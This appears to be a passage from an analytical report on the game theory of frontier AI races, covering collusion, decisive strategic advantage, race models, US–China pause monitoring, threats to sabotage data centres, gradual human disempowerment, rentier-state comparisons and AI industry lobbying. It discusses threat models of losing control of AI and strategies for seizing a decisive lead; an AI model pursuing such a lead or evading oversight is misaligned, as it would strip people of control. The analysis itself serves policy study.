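Tacit collusion depends on rivals being able to punish a defector later. A secret training run could remove that threat by giving its owner a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that rivals can no longer check or punish it. A developer might gain one by automating its research so much earlier than the others that they never catch up, and a state might do so by becoming able to disable a rival's weapons or computer networks. An evaluator who uncovers a secret training run therefore helps only if the other developers can still respond.

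### Adding a prize to the basic condition

As before, n equal firms share a profit of π per period, and a firm that defects captures the whole market for one period. Suppose it then keeps the market permanently with probability p, and otherwise faces the usual price war and earns nothing.

- Holding back is worth π/[n(1 − δ)], as before.
- Defecting is worth π + pδπ/(1 − δ).

Restraint pays at least as well as defection if 1/n ≥ 1 − δ + pδ, which rearranges to

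δ(1 − p) ≥ 1 − 1/n.

The table gives the highest p at which firms still hold back when δ is 0.9. In the last column, the winner earns ten times the market's profit in every later period, because a decisive lead in AI could bring gains far beyond AI sales.

| Players | Prize is the market | Prize is ten times the market |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 44% (4/9) | 4.4% |
| 3 | 26% | 2.6% |
| 4 | 17% (1/6) | 1.7% |

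These figures are only illustrative. They assume equal firms that agree on p, a single attempt to win, and no chance that anyone wins while all hold back. They also leave out any shared risk of disaster, which would favour restraint.

More patience hardly helps, because as δ approaches 1 the limits in the middle column rise only to 1/n, which is 50 per cent for two players and 25 per cent for four. A firm that holds back gets 1/n of the market for ever, so it will gamble if its chance of getting the whole market for ever is better than 1/n.

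*When Does Predation Dominate Collusion?* (Wiseman, 2016) shows that patience can even destroy collusion in industries where a price war can bankrupt firms. In the model, financial strength rises and falls, and the stronger firm is more likely to survive a war. Suppose the stronger of two very patient firms has a 60 per cent chance of surviving. While it is ahead, it will accept no less than 60 per cent of all future profits, and its rival will demand the same once their positions reverse. They cannot both have 60 per cent, so the firm that is ahead attacks at once. The weaker firm could promise generous terms, but it would break that promise once it became strong.

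One of Wiseman's examples is the contest for steamboat passengers between New Jersey and Manhattan from 1824 to 1826. Cornelius Vanderbilt's Union Line at one point charged nothing and added a free dinner, and its poorer rival eventually collapsed.

Wiseman expects his result to matter in new industries that need large capital investments, which describes frontier AI well. But he assumes for this result that no newcomers enter, and he finds that the possibility of entry can help incumbents collude, because a newcomer is less willing to fight several of them than one. Fighting can also be pointless when customers' tastes differ. In one of his examples, two firms with different products earn twice as much together as either would alone, so neither would gain by driving the other out.

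### Races with a single winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a single race between several teams to build a transformative AI, so teams have no chance to retaliate. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI then succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team receives 1 if it succeeds, 0 after a disaster and 1 − e if another team succeeds, so e measures the enmity between teams.

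The table applies their formulas with μ = 2, so capabilities can differ by twice as much as a team could gain by dropping all precautions. The percentages are the chance of a disaster.

| What teams know | Two teams, e = 1 | Four teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Four teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 33% | 60% | 19% | 36% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 61% | 23% | 39% |

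More teams usually mean more danger, except when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, the winner among many teams is unlikely to be a weak one that cut corners. Less enmity between teams always reduces the danger.

Armstrong and his co-authors were surprised to find that knowledge generally makes a race more dangerous. A team that knows it is just ahead of a rival gives up safety until the rival no longer finds it worthwhile to compete. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) seems to conflict with this. It models two firms that advance until each decides to stop for good. If each can see immediately when the other stops, stopping first is less risky because the rival will stop too. If they find out too slowly, both may race until there is a disaster.

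In Armstrong's model, teams learn one another's strength before making a single, final choice, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's, firms see what a rival has done and then choose again. An evaluator may therefore slow a race by reporting that a rival has paused, but speed it up by reporting that the rival is a month behind. Fudenberg and Koh also find that both firms race until disaster when news is slow and each thinks it likely enough that the other would never stop.

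*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that each divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed. Beyond a critical market size, firms keep racing even though each expects the arrival of artificial general intelligence to do it more harm than good. Dziuda explains in a UChicago Harris article (2026) that a firm that drops out would still suffer from a disaster its rivals caused, so it may as well try to win.

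A prize can have a large effect even if it does not go entirely to the first arrival. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs advancing from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, a lab one year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other has a 55 per cent chance of winning the commercial prize, compared with one third if all three are level.

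| Arrangement | Time taken | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Two labs race for the prize | 28 months | 53% |
| Three labs race for the prize | 18 months | 75% |
| Four labs race for the prize | 15 months | 81% |
| Three labs, prize awarded by lottery | 55 months | 12% |
| Three labs under a common rule that maximises joint profit | 69 months | 6% |

Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the pull of the prize so that three labs would race at that speed. The results are therefore not forecasts, and the comparison between the rows is more useful. Taking speed out of the contest for the prize removes most of the danger, even though each lab still counts only a third of the hazard it creates.

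According to UChicago Harris, Bueno de Mesquita's team argues that if one firm convincingly commits to slowing down, its competitors should slow down too. Gan finds instead that their response depends on the size of the prize for winning. When one of three labs slows down slightly, the other two do the same only if the prize is worth more than three times what each surviving lab would have anyway. If it is worth less, they speed up.

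Experiments suggest that people will take large risks to win a prize. In the game used in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), which *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes in more detail, a player advances each round by 1 if it develops safely and by 1.5 if it does not. Whoever is ahead at the end wins 100 but may then lose everything, with a probability that depends on how often it chose the unsafe option. *Falling Behind* reports that players often chose the unsafe option even when this risk could reach 90 per cent. But only the winner could lose everything, so the game measures willingness to take a private risk and leaves out the shared disaster that AI developers fear.

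### A finish line that everyone can see

The experimenters also hid the number of rounds, because players who know which round is last have no reason to hold back in it, and therefore none in the rounds before it. A decisive AI system could create such a last round. If two states learned that such a system would become possible in exactly three years, both would race in the third year whatever had happened before, so the threat of racing then would not deter either of them from racing in the first two.

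Restraint is easier to sustain when the end date is uncertain than when it is known. With a discount factor (δ) of 0.9, two players can still hold back if the chance that any given year is the last is at most 44 per cent, and four players can if it is at most 17 per cent. Restraint is therefore most at risk when rivals become confident about the same end date.

### How likely a decisive lead is

The top developers held only short leads over each other in 2026. OpenAI matched Anthropic's best public model within two days in September, and open-weight models were a few months behind the frontier. Ideas spread through publications, departing staff and model outputs. If this continues, a developer that raced ahead would win customers only for a short time, and p would be close to zero.

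People who expect a decisive lead think that AI research by AI will change this. METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, which shows that the effect has begun but not that it favours one developer. Even if all developers accelerate equally, a lead of a few months becomes more valuable. In Gan's scenario, the first half of the advance takes about 15 months and the second half about three, so a rival three months behind on the same path would be only halfway when the leader finished.

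Whether the rival then catches up depends on how it learns. A companion paper, *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), models a country six months behind the leader. At first, 81 per cent of the country's progress comes from knowledge that spreads from the leader. Less knowledge spreads as the gap closes, so the follower needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. Gan chose the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time to match the AI Futures Project's scenario, and no measurement from 2026 confirms them.

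A better model also doesn't by itself give its owner power over rivals. A key question in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) is whether the winner could turn a technological lead into a decisive advantage. A developer would still need customers, chips and its government's permission, and a state with a superior model would still face a rival's nuclear weapons unless the model could disable them.

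The record of 2026 is good evidence that ordinary leads do not last, but it cannot be used to tell whether p is 1 per cent or 5 per cent for a breakthrough that has never happened. If the prize is worth ten times the market, two players would hold back at one of those values and not at the other. Actors also respond to what they believe about p. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

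### Two states in a race

States may value winning more than companies do, because a losing company can be sold or wound up, while a losing state may fear for its independence. Investment theory normally predicts that decision-makers will wait when an outcome is very uncertain. Tan notes in *The Suicide Region* that the United States and China are accelerating instead, and models their rivalry as a game in which each may act early to pre-empt the other.

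How much the loser stands to lose can decide the outcome. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a state receives 1 if it wins safely and 1 − W if it loses safely, where W is the size of the winner's advantage. Suppose two states are equal, and a state that races alone wins 73 per cent of the time. If a racing state wins, there is a 15 per cent chance of a disaster that leaves both with nothing. A state that pauses can still win, and does so safely. On these assumptions:

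- If W is below about 0.21, each state pauses whatever the other does.
- If W is between 0.21 and 0.47, each does what it expects the other to do.
- If W is above 0.47, each races whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both paused.

In the middle range, the two states need only trust each other to show restraint. In the highest range, they need an enforceable agreement or a way to punish a defector before it wins.

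The time available to punish cheating may shrink during a pause. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, both countries stop advancing their models but keep adding chips, so a secret programme could catch up faster each year. The follower would need 12 months to match the leader's models at the start of the pause, but only 5.7 months after two years. The less time the leader has to respond, the more it must spend on monitoring to deter cheating. In Gan's example, monitoring costs more than a country gains from cooperating once the catch-up time falls below 6.9 months, which happens almost 19 months into the pause. Halving the cost of monitoring extends cooperation to nearly 32 months, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start.

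Plan A, a proposal linked to the AI Futures Project, would have the two countries pause from 2035 to 2040, far longer than any of these periods. Gan's dates depend on assumed national payoffs, so they show the direction of the problem better than its timing. They also reverse the usual finding that similar firms collude more easily, because a follower with as many chips as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, leaving less time to respond to a secret advance.

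### Sabotage as a substitute for retaliation

A state that could not punish its rival after losing might threaten to stop the rival from winning. Fudenberg and Koh mention two proposals of this kind, in which the United States and China would sustain cooperation by threatening to sabotage or destroy each other's data centres. One is from the AI Futures Project, and the other is from the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang (2025).

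In the extended condition, sabotage that succeeds with probability q reduces the defector's chance of winning from p to p(1 − q). Suppose p is 20 per cent and the prize is worth ten times the market. Two players with a δ of 0.9 hold back only if a defector's chance of winning is at most 4.4 per cent, so sabotage would have to succeed at least 78 per cent of the time.

A threat to attack is costly to carry out, which normally makes it hard to believe. Here it may be believable, because a state that expects to lose for good has little reason to spare the expense. But the threat has weaknesses that ordinary retaliation does not:

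- The state must discover the project before it succeeds and be able to reach it. A rival could spread its chips across many sites or put them underground.
- The same chips can train a new model or serve customers, so a state might attack a rival that was keeping to the restraint. Firms recover from a mistaken price war, but a mistaken attack on a data centre could start a real one.
- The rival may strike back, and a nuclear power could do so with more than computer code.
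- A state that expects sabotage has a reason to hide its work and finish sooner, which makes restraint harder to observe.

The threat also needs a clear trigger. Two governments with different ideas of what counts as a dangerous project could misread each other, as Farrell's two firms did, with much worse consequences. Companies have no lawful equivalent to this threat, so a developer that feared a rival's breakthrough could only race, complain to a regulator or ask its government to intervene.

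### The US–China dialogue

Talks between governments could make such mistakes less likely. On 25 September 2026, after Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington, the White House announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' statements side by side. They are almost identical, except that the American one uses "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred term, and the Chinese one uses "AI". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, both leaders had agreed to use Trump's term.

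In a speech on 10 November, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also quotes him saying the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He did not propose limits on how fast either country develops AI.

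Six days later, the US government tightened its chip controls again. According to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, companies based outside the United States now need licences to ship advanced American AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, where Chinese firms might use them remotely. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. The controls favour restraint by slowing China's efforts to catch up, which gives the United States more time to respond to a secret Chinese advance. But they may also convince China that the United States is seeking a permanent lead, which would give China more reason to race.

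The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen. In its account of the meeting, China promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports no major breakthrough. Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed that AI should not take major military actions on its own, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). On the same day, Trump told other leaders that the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reports that the two governments still had to settle the details of the incident channel.

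An incident channel would let one government explain an accident before the other mistook it for an attack. It would not reveal a secret training run, because a cheating government would have no reason to report one. Shared testing methods might eventually help the two sides agree on which models are dangerous, and therefore on what would count as a defection. Neither measure gives either country a way to check how fast the other is moving, or to punish it in time if it defects.

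## Whether citizens without earnings are worth competing for

If most people stop earning a wage, rivalry among the companies and governments that control AI will protect them only if those rivals compete for the public. States and companies also compete for chips, scientists and military power, so the United States and China could race each other for years without offering their citizens anything extra.

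### What rivalry can pass on to people

Suppose that winning one person's business or support is worth v to a company or government, and that serving that person costs c. The net gain is v − c. Competing rivals can offer lower prices, better services or cash until they have given away that whole gain, whereas colluding rivals keep it. If v is less than c, there is no gain to give away, so adding more rivals would not help that person.

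The monthly figures in this table are invented.

| Person and offer | v | c | Most that rivalry can pass on |
|---|---|---|---|
| A worker who would pay $30 for an AI subscription | $30 | $8 | $22 |
| A person without earnings who sees adverts in a free version | $2 | $1 | $1 |
| The same person, when advertisers expect few purchases | $0.50 | $1 | Nothing |
| The same person, offered cash for political support | $100 | None | $100 |

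The $100 in the last row is not enough to live on if food and rent cost $1,000, so rivals might give people free AI but not a living income. Collusion also does less harm as v falls. It could cost the worker $22 a month but the person who sees adverts only $1.

AI may also lower c. If the free version cost 10 cents a month to run instead of $1, 50 cents of advertising revenue would cover it. Cheaper robots and energy could also make food and housing cheaper, though land would stay scarce.

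### How much AI companies earn from consumers

Individuals still provide a large part of AI revenue. OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, half of it from individuals and half from businesses, according to Infobae's *OpenAI facturó USD 10.000 millones en tres meses* (2026). Gulf News reported that OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, put the individuals' share at roughly 75 per cent in October 2024. It had fallen to 60 per cent by the start of 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI CFO tells shareholders enterprise revenue has overtaken ChatGPT*. Revenue from individuals still grew by 20 per cent in the third quarter, but much more slowly than business revenue.

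Individuals would have provided nearly a fifth of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue even if none of Anthropic's $17 billion in the same quarter came from them. The estimate is rough because Anthropic counts sales through cloud providers and OpenAI does not.

Most ChatGPT users pay nothing. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) reports about 100 million paying customers, or 8.5 per cent of weekly users. If they provided all of the $5 billion, each paid about $17 a month. OpenAI began showing adverts this year, and the results are unclear so far. It made an operating loss of $10.9 billion in the quarter, so its free service may depend on investors tolerating losses and does not prove that v exceeds c.

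People without earnings might have more time to look at adverts, but advertisers pay mainly to reach people who can buy things. Data from people without earnings may also lose value if Goldstein and Salib are right that developers now depend on it much less.

AI companies may still need the public as their revenue from businesses grows, because many of those businesses sell to households. A supermarket that pays OpenAI for software gets the money from its shoppers. If the shoppers lost their wages, the supermarket would buy less software.

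### Why institutions might stop serving people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that companies and governments serve people largely because they depend on them. Companies need workers, who spend their wages on what companies sell. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which gives them a reason to educate people and keep them reasonably content. People also influence institutions deliberately, for example through votes and boycotts, but the paper suggests that institutions' dependence on people may matter more.

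AI could end companies' and governments' dependence on people without a coup or a rogue machine. A company that kept its human staff would lose business to competitors that replaced theirs, and a government that relied on human soldiers might fall behind a rival's autonomous forces. As people earned and contributed less, they would have less power to resist further replacement.

Kulveit and colleagues describe two possible outcomes. People might live well, perhaps on generous transfers, but lose most of their influence over what the economy produces. In the worse outcome, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people cannot afford necessities even though the economy looks rich.

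*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion by comparing AI to oil. Powerful actors, it argues, care about people because they bring in taxes or profits and because they can help remove a ruler. A government builds schools partly because educated workers pay more tax. If it can tax a few AI companies instead, it loses that reason to build them. Drago and Laine consider the objection that parents will always want human teachers. They reply that this preference won't keep schools funded if parents have no income and the government gains nothing from funding them.

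One suggested way to tell whether a government is becoming less dependent on its citizens' taxes is to track the share of its revenue that comes from AI companies. Corporate taxes made up 11.5 per cent of the average OECD country's government revenue in 2022, while oil provides about 30 per cent in Norway and 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia. A government that drew as large a share from AI companies as these two draw from oil would need its citizens' taxes much less.

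Rivalry between states might even leave citizens worse off. Drago and Laine warn that a state that taxed AI companies to pay everyone an income could fall behind other states. Suppose two governments each have $1 trillion to spend and one gives $300 billion to its citizens. The other can then invest 43 per cent more than the first in data centres and weapons. If both expected the other to limit such investment, each could afford to give its citizens more. Tacit restraint between states would help the public in this case, though it would harm the public if states instead limited what they offered citizens.

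*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of Kulveit and colleagues and a similar scenario, points out that gradual scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled while companies still needed people for many jobs, those people would keep their earnings and some bargaining power. *The Intelligence Curse* proposes preserving that power by developing technologies that keep people relevant.

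### Who buys things when wages fall

Companies as a group gain from well-paid workers because workers are also customers. Kulveit and colleagues note that consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of US output, and that about 60 per cent of output goes to pay for labour. But no single company can keep wages up across the economy. A firm that replaces 1,000 workers on $50,000 a year saves up to $50 million a year. If those workers had spent 1 per cent of their pay on its products, it loses only $500,000 a year in sales. Tacit restraint could keep wages up only if nearly every employer held back from replacing workers, and that group would be far larger than any that has coordinated without talking in experiments.

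Falling wages also do not necessarily leave goods unsold. In standard economic models, income that does not go to workers goes to the owners of capital, who spend or invest it. The effect on workers depends on how fast output grows as labour's share of income falls.

| | Output | Labour's share | Total wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 100 | 60% | 60 |
| Tenfold growth | 1,000 | 6% | 60 |
| Threefold growth | 300 | 6% | 18 |
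| Machines do all the work | 1,000 | 0% | 0 |

With tenfold growth, workers would earn as much in total as they do today, but 94 per cent of income would go to owners of capital, so companies would gain much more by serving those owners. Drago and Laine imagine much of the economy running in loops without ordinary consumers. An AI company might buy electricity from a power company that buys robots from a manufacturer that buys AI, while the owners spend their profits on going to Mars.

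Wages may also be a poor warning sign. Kulveit and colleagues illustrate their argument with a model inspired by Korinek and Suh's 2024 simulations. In the model, wages grow while machines take over the early tasks, then collapse before machines can do everything. A decade of rising pay would therefore be compatible with the pessimistic view.

People who own capital would still be worth serving. Norway's oil fund is worth more than $300,000 per citizen, according to Drago and Laine. At a return of 3 per cent, each citizen's share would provide about $9,000 a year without anyone working. A public fund that owned shares in AI companies could do the same, but most countries have nothing on that scale, and many people have few savings of their own.

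Government transfers would also give people money to spend, and companies would compete for it as they do for money earned as wages. But companies as a group would lose by paying for these transfers. If a tax takes $1,000 from them and the recipients spend it all on goods that cost $700 to supply, the companies get back $300 in profit and are $700 worse off. Competition could give recipients low prices and good service once they had the money, but a government would have to want to give them the money. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden to the state, because people would depend on the government for their income when it no longer depended on them for taxes.

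### When rulers buy broad support

Selectorate theory explains when governments look after the public. In *Leader Survival, Revolutions and the Nature of Government Finance*, Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and Alastair Smith describe leaders who mainly want to stay in power. Each leader needs the support of a winning coalition (W) drawn from the selectorate (S), everyone with a say in choosing the leader. A directly elected president needs about half of S, while the head of a military junta needs only some of the officers.

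Leaders can reward supporters with private goods, such as cash and contracts, or with public goods that benefit everyone. Suppose a leader can spend $1 billion on either cash for supporters or clean water worth $500 to each citizen. With 1,000 supporters, each would get $1 million in cash and prefer it to the water. If there were 10 million supporters, each would get only $100, so the water would be the better reward. The leader should switch to clean water once there are more than 2 million supporters, because each one's share of the cash is then less than $500.

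Public goods can also pay for themselves. If clean water makes people healthier and raises output by $4 billion, a 30 per cent tax brings in $1.2 billion, and even the leader with 1,000 supporters should provide it. In the formal version by Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2008), in *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, government revenue is

R + N × t × f(g).

R is income that needs little work from citizens, such as oil revenue or foreign aid. N is the number of taxpayers, t is the tax rate, and f(g) is what each taxpayer produces, which rises with the supply of public goods, g. AI that replaced workers would raise R, and better public goods would then add little to output. The leader who needs 1,000 supporters would stop providing clean water, while the leader who needs 10 million would continue. The theory is therefore less pessimistic than *The Intelligence Curse* about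 countries where leaders actually need millions of votes.

A small coalition also weakens competition between leaders. A challenger can offer the ruler's supporters more now but may replace them after taking power. In the model, a supporter who changes sides has a W/S chance of a lasting place in the new coalition. The chance is one half under an elected president, but only one in 1,000 where the ruler needs 1,000 supporters out of a million. Supporters facing such low odds stay loyal for a modest reward, so the ruler keeps more of the country's income.

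People outside the coalition can still threaten revolution. A ruler can respond by providing more public goods or by restricting those that help people organise, such as a free press and the right to assemble. Restrictions damage the economy, which reduces a ruler's income much more if it comes from taxes than if it comes from oil. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith found in statistical tests that governments with oil revenue or aid reduced public goods under revolutionary pressure and were more likely to become more authoritarian. Governments without such income provided more public goods and democratised.

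### What citizens could offer besides money

People without jobs can still vote, and AI companies' spending on politics suggests that they still care how people vote. But rivals will spend no more on a vote than the cheapest way of winning it requires. If an AI system could win someone over with $5 of personalized messages, no party would need to offer that person $100 of services. Kulveit and colleagues also fear that elections could continue while politicians leave more and more decisions to AI systems that few people understand.

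Governments value legitimacy because they cannot force everyone to obey. Most people pay their taxes and follow the rules voluntarily, and those who enforce the rules can refuse an order to fire on a crowd. AI surveillance and autonomous weapons could make force easier to use and replace the people who might refuse. A government would then lose less by being unpopular.

Conflict among elites might make ordinary people more valuable, since a faction without an army may seek popular support. But a leader who fears rival elites more than mass protest has less reason to share power widely. Smith (2023) finds that the direction of institutional change depends on whether the masses or the elites pose the greater threat. When both threats are high, leaders have to gamble on which is worse, and institutions become highly volatile. If AI made crowds easier to control without making elites trust one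 another, the threat from elites would matter more.

The people in charge may also want others to live well. Anthropic and OpenAI both have missions that mention benefiting humanity, and generosity takes a smaller share of output as the world gets richer. Giving 10 billion people $10,000 each would cost $100 trillion a year, about 15 per cent of world output in Goldstein and Salib's scenario for 2045. But a generous company or government might lose ground to rivals that reinvested everything. Its successors might also be less generous, and people without leverage could do little about it.

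### How oil states have treated their citizens

Rentier states, which live mainly on income from oil or other resources, are the nearest comparison. Most studies find that resource income is associated with worse health and education. *From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog, 2023) explains that many of these studies are biased because they compare oil states with equally rich countries that have no oil. A poor country that strikes oil becomes rich long before its schools can match those of a country that grew rich through its workers' skills. A few studies avoid this bias by adjusting only for conditions before the oil arrived, and they find that oil improved people's lives on average. Citizens can therefore become less important to their government and still end up better off than they were.

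Countries vary widely around the average. Eibl and Hertog compare two that were very poor in the 1970s and were then each ruled by a single autocrat for decades.

| | Oman | Equatorial Guinea |
|---|---|---|
| Resource income per person per year, 1995–2014 | Just over $8,000 | Just over $8,000 |
| Child deaths per 1,000 live births, 1971 | 159 | 263 |
| Child deaths per 1,000 live births, 2010 | 9 | 109 |
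| Regional average, 2010 | 32 | 89 |

Oil money alone did not make Oman's government generous to its citizens. Sultan Said, who ruled when the oil was discovered in the mid-1960s, spent 75 per cent of his 1968 budget on defence and 0.8 per cent on education. He told British diplomats that Britain had lost India because it "educated the people". Meanwhile a left-wing rebellion in the southern region of Dhofar grew into a movement to overthrow the government, and a second group began organising in the rest of the country. In July 1970 the sultan's son, Qaboos, deposed him with British backing.

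Qaboos believed that development would prevent a revolution. The number of schools rose from 3 in 1970 to 68 in 1973, and the number of clinics from 13 to 29. Oil revenue was growing so fast that he could also increase military spending. By 1976 he had defeated the rebels. Omanis had been valuable to him because they might have joined the rebellion, even though he did not need their taxes.

Eibl and Hertog then tested this explanation on countries around the world since 1950. In oil-rich states where a mass movement threatened to take over the central government, secondary school enrolment was 15 percentage points higher over the next 15 years than they estimate it would otherwise have been. They found no systematic improvement when the movement only wanted a region to secede, or when the country had little oil. The result is based on nine countries, and the benefits appeared only where the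 movements were left-wing. Governments also used more physical repression after such threats.

These findings seem to contradict those of Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, who found that governments with oil revenue or aid cut public goods under pressure. This may be partly because Bueno de Mesquita and Smith count freedoms such as assembly as public goods, while Eibl and Hertog measure schooling and health, which a ruler can expand while restricting freedoms. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's finding also covers aid, whereas Eibl and Hertog's result disappears when they replace oil with minerals or foreign aid.

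Cordella and Onder (2020) conclude in *Sharing Oil Rents and Political Violence* that giving away a large share of oil wealth can prevent conflict, but giving away a small share can trigger it. They find that direct payments to people are the most effective. If AI wealth worked the same way, rulers would have a reason to share it only if they feared unrest, and they would then have a reason to share a large part of it.

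Drago and Laine doubt that Oman is a useful model for AI, partly because a ruler who gives in to a threat can return to repression later. Oman's record weakens this objection, because child mortality was still very low 40 years after the coup, and Eibl and Hertog expect welfare systems to last because cutting them gives opponents a cause. But Drago and Laine also argue that AI surveillance and cheap drones could prevent the threat from arising. A ruler with enough machines might not need the human soldiers and officials that Said and Qaboos relied on, any of whom might have joined the rebels.

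Norway provided for its people without a rebellion. It had been a stable democracy with capable officials for decades before it found oil. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti in which most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. Selectorate theory would predict this, since Norwegian leaders needed broad support both before and after the discovery. The United States and other democracies might similarly share AI wealth if their elections still decide who governs. However, Norwegians kept working and paying taxes, and their government still gets about 70 per cent of its revenue from sources other than oil, so it has never governed people whose taxes it didn't need.

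## Competition and joint lobbying for the favour of regulators and the public

AI companies have reasons to court both the officials who write the rules and the public, since most people still vote and buy things. Two political networks with money from AI companies, executives and investors spent at least $117 million on the US midterm elections of November 2026, mostly to support opposing policies. Yet five weeks before the vote, six companies that compete with or supply one another signed the same safety accord at the White House.

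### Why rivals lobby both together and against each other

Suppose replacing many state laws with one federal law would save each of five developers $30 million, and a campaign for the federal law would cost $60 million. The law would benefit all five, whoever paid for the campaign. Together they would save $150 million, but none would pay for the campaign alone, and each would prefer to let the other four pay. Economists call this free riding. Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that small groups overcome it more easily than large ones. Five developers can see who contributes, and one that stays out this year may need the others' help with another bill next year.

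A government contract is different, because only the winner benefits. Suppose a contract would yield $200 million in profit, and each company's chance of winning equals its share of total lobbying spending. Two rivals would spend $50 million each, and four would spend $37.5 million each. If the two rivals both halved their spending, their chances would stay the same and each would save $25 million, so they have a motive for tacit restraint in lobbying too. But restraint would be difficult to sustain, because private lobbying is hard for rivals to observe and a large contract may come up only once in several years.

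A reputation for safety is worth more to a company if its rivals lack one. The same companies can therefore have reason both to campaign together for a law and to attack one another's safety records.

### Opposing money in the midterm elections

Leading the Future wants a single set of light national AI rules, while Public First wants stricter oversight. The table combines figures from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* and Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*.

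| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main known donors | OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman; the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | Anthropic, which gave half of the $80 million raised by Public First Action |
| Spent on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates for Congress backed | 48 | 17 |
| Candidates who won | 41, with two races still undecided | 10 |
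| Spent on Alex Bores's primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

Brockman and his wife gave their own money, so their donations are weaker evidence of OpenAI's position than Anthropic's corporate donation is of Anthropic's.

Leading the Future won more often partly because it backed many candidates in safe seats. Most of its candidates in competitive races lost, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, which cites WIRED. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that a committee closely linked to Leading the Future helped spend $4.8 million on the Republican senator Darline Graham, who lost in South Carolina, a state Donald Trump had won by 18 points in 2024.

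The two networks clashed most directly over Bores, who wrote New York's AI law and ran for Congress in Manhattan. He lost the June primary even though Public First spent nearly twice as much as its opponents. Much of the $23 million in spending probably cancelled out, as in the contract example. If the networks had been colluding tacitly, they would have had good reason to avoid such an expensive fight.

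Candidates did not always adopt their donors' views. NDTV Profit reports that Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then supported state AI rules that the group's donors oppose. But a donor may need only a few allies to block a law, since most bills need 60 votes to pass the Senate.

### The Pentagon contract

In July 2025 the US Defense Department chose Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI to develop AI for national security, according to *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025). Anthropic's Claude later became the only AI model on the department's classified network. In February 2026 the department asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions on military use, but Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or weapons that could decide to strike without direct human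 oversight.

The Trump administration then labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which lets the government keep a company's products out of defence work. Within hours, OpenAI agreed to supply its models for classified use (Nolan, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon*). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had publicly supported Anthropic's two limits. OpenAI claims in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) that its contract protects the same limits and adds a third, on high-stakes automated decisions. The contract permits "all lawful purposes", but OpenAI keeps the models in the cloud, where it can run its own safety checks. OpenAI also asked the department to offer every developer the same terms.

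Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton School told Nolan that the developers could have "closed ranks" against the Pentagon, but had let the government play them off against one another. If each developer had refused on its own because it expected the others to refuse, their restraint would have been tacit. OpenAI defected from that restraint if its contract accepted weaker limits than Anthropic wanted, but OpenAI denies that it did. An agreement to refuse together would have been legally risky after *Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association*, although the lawyers in that case wanted higher pay and the developers would have wanted limits on use.

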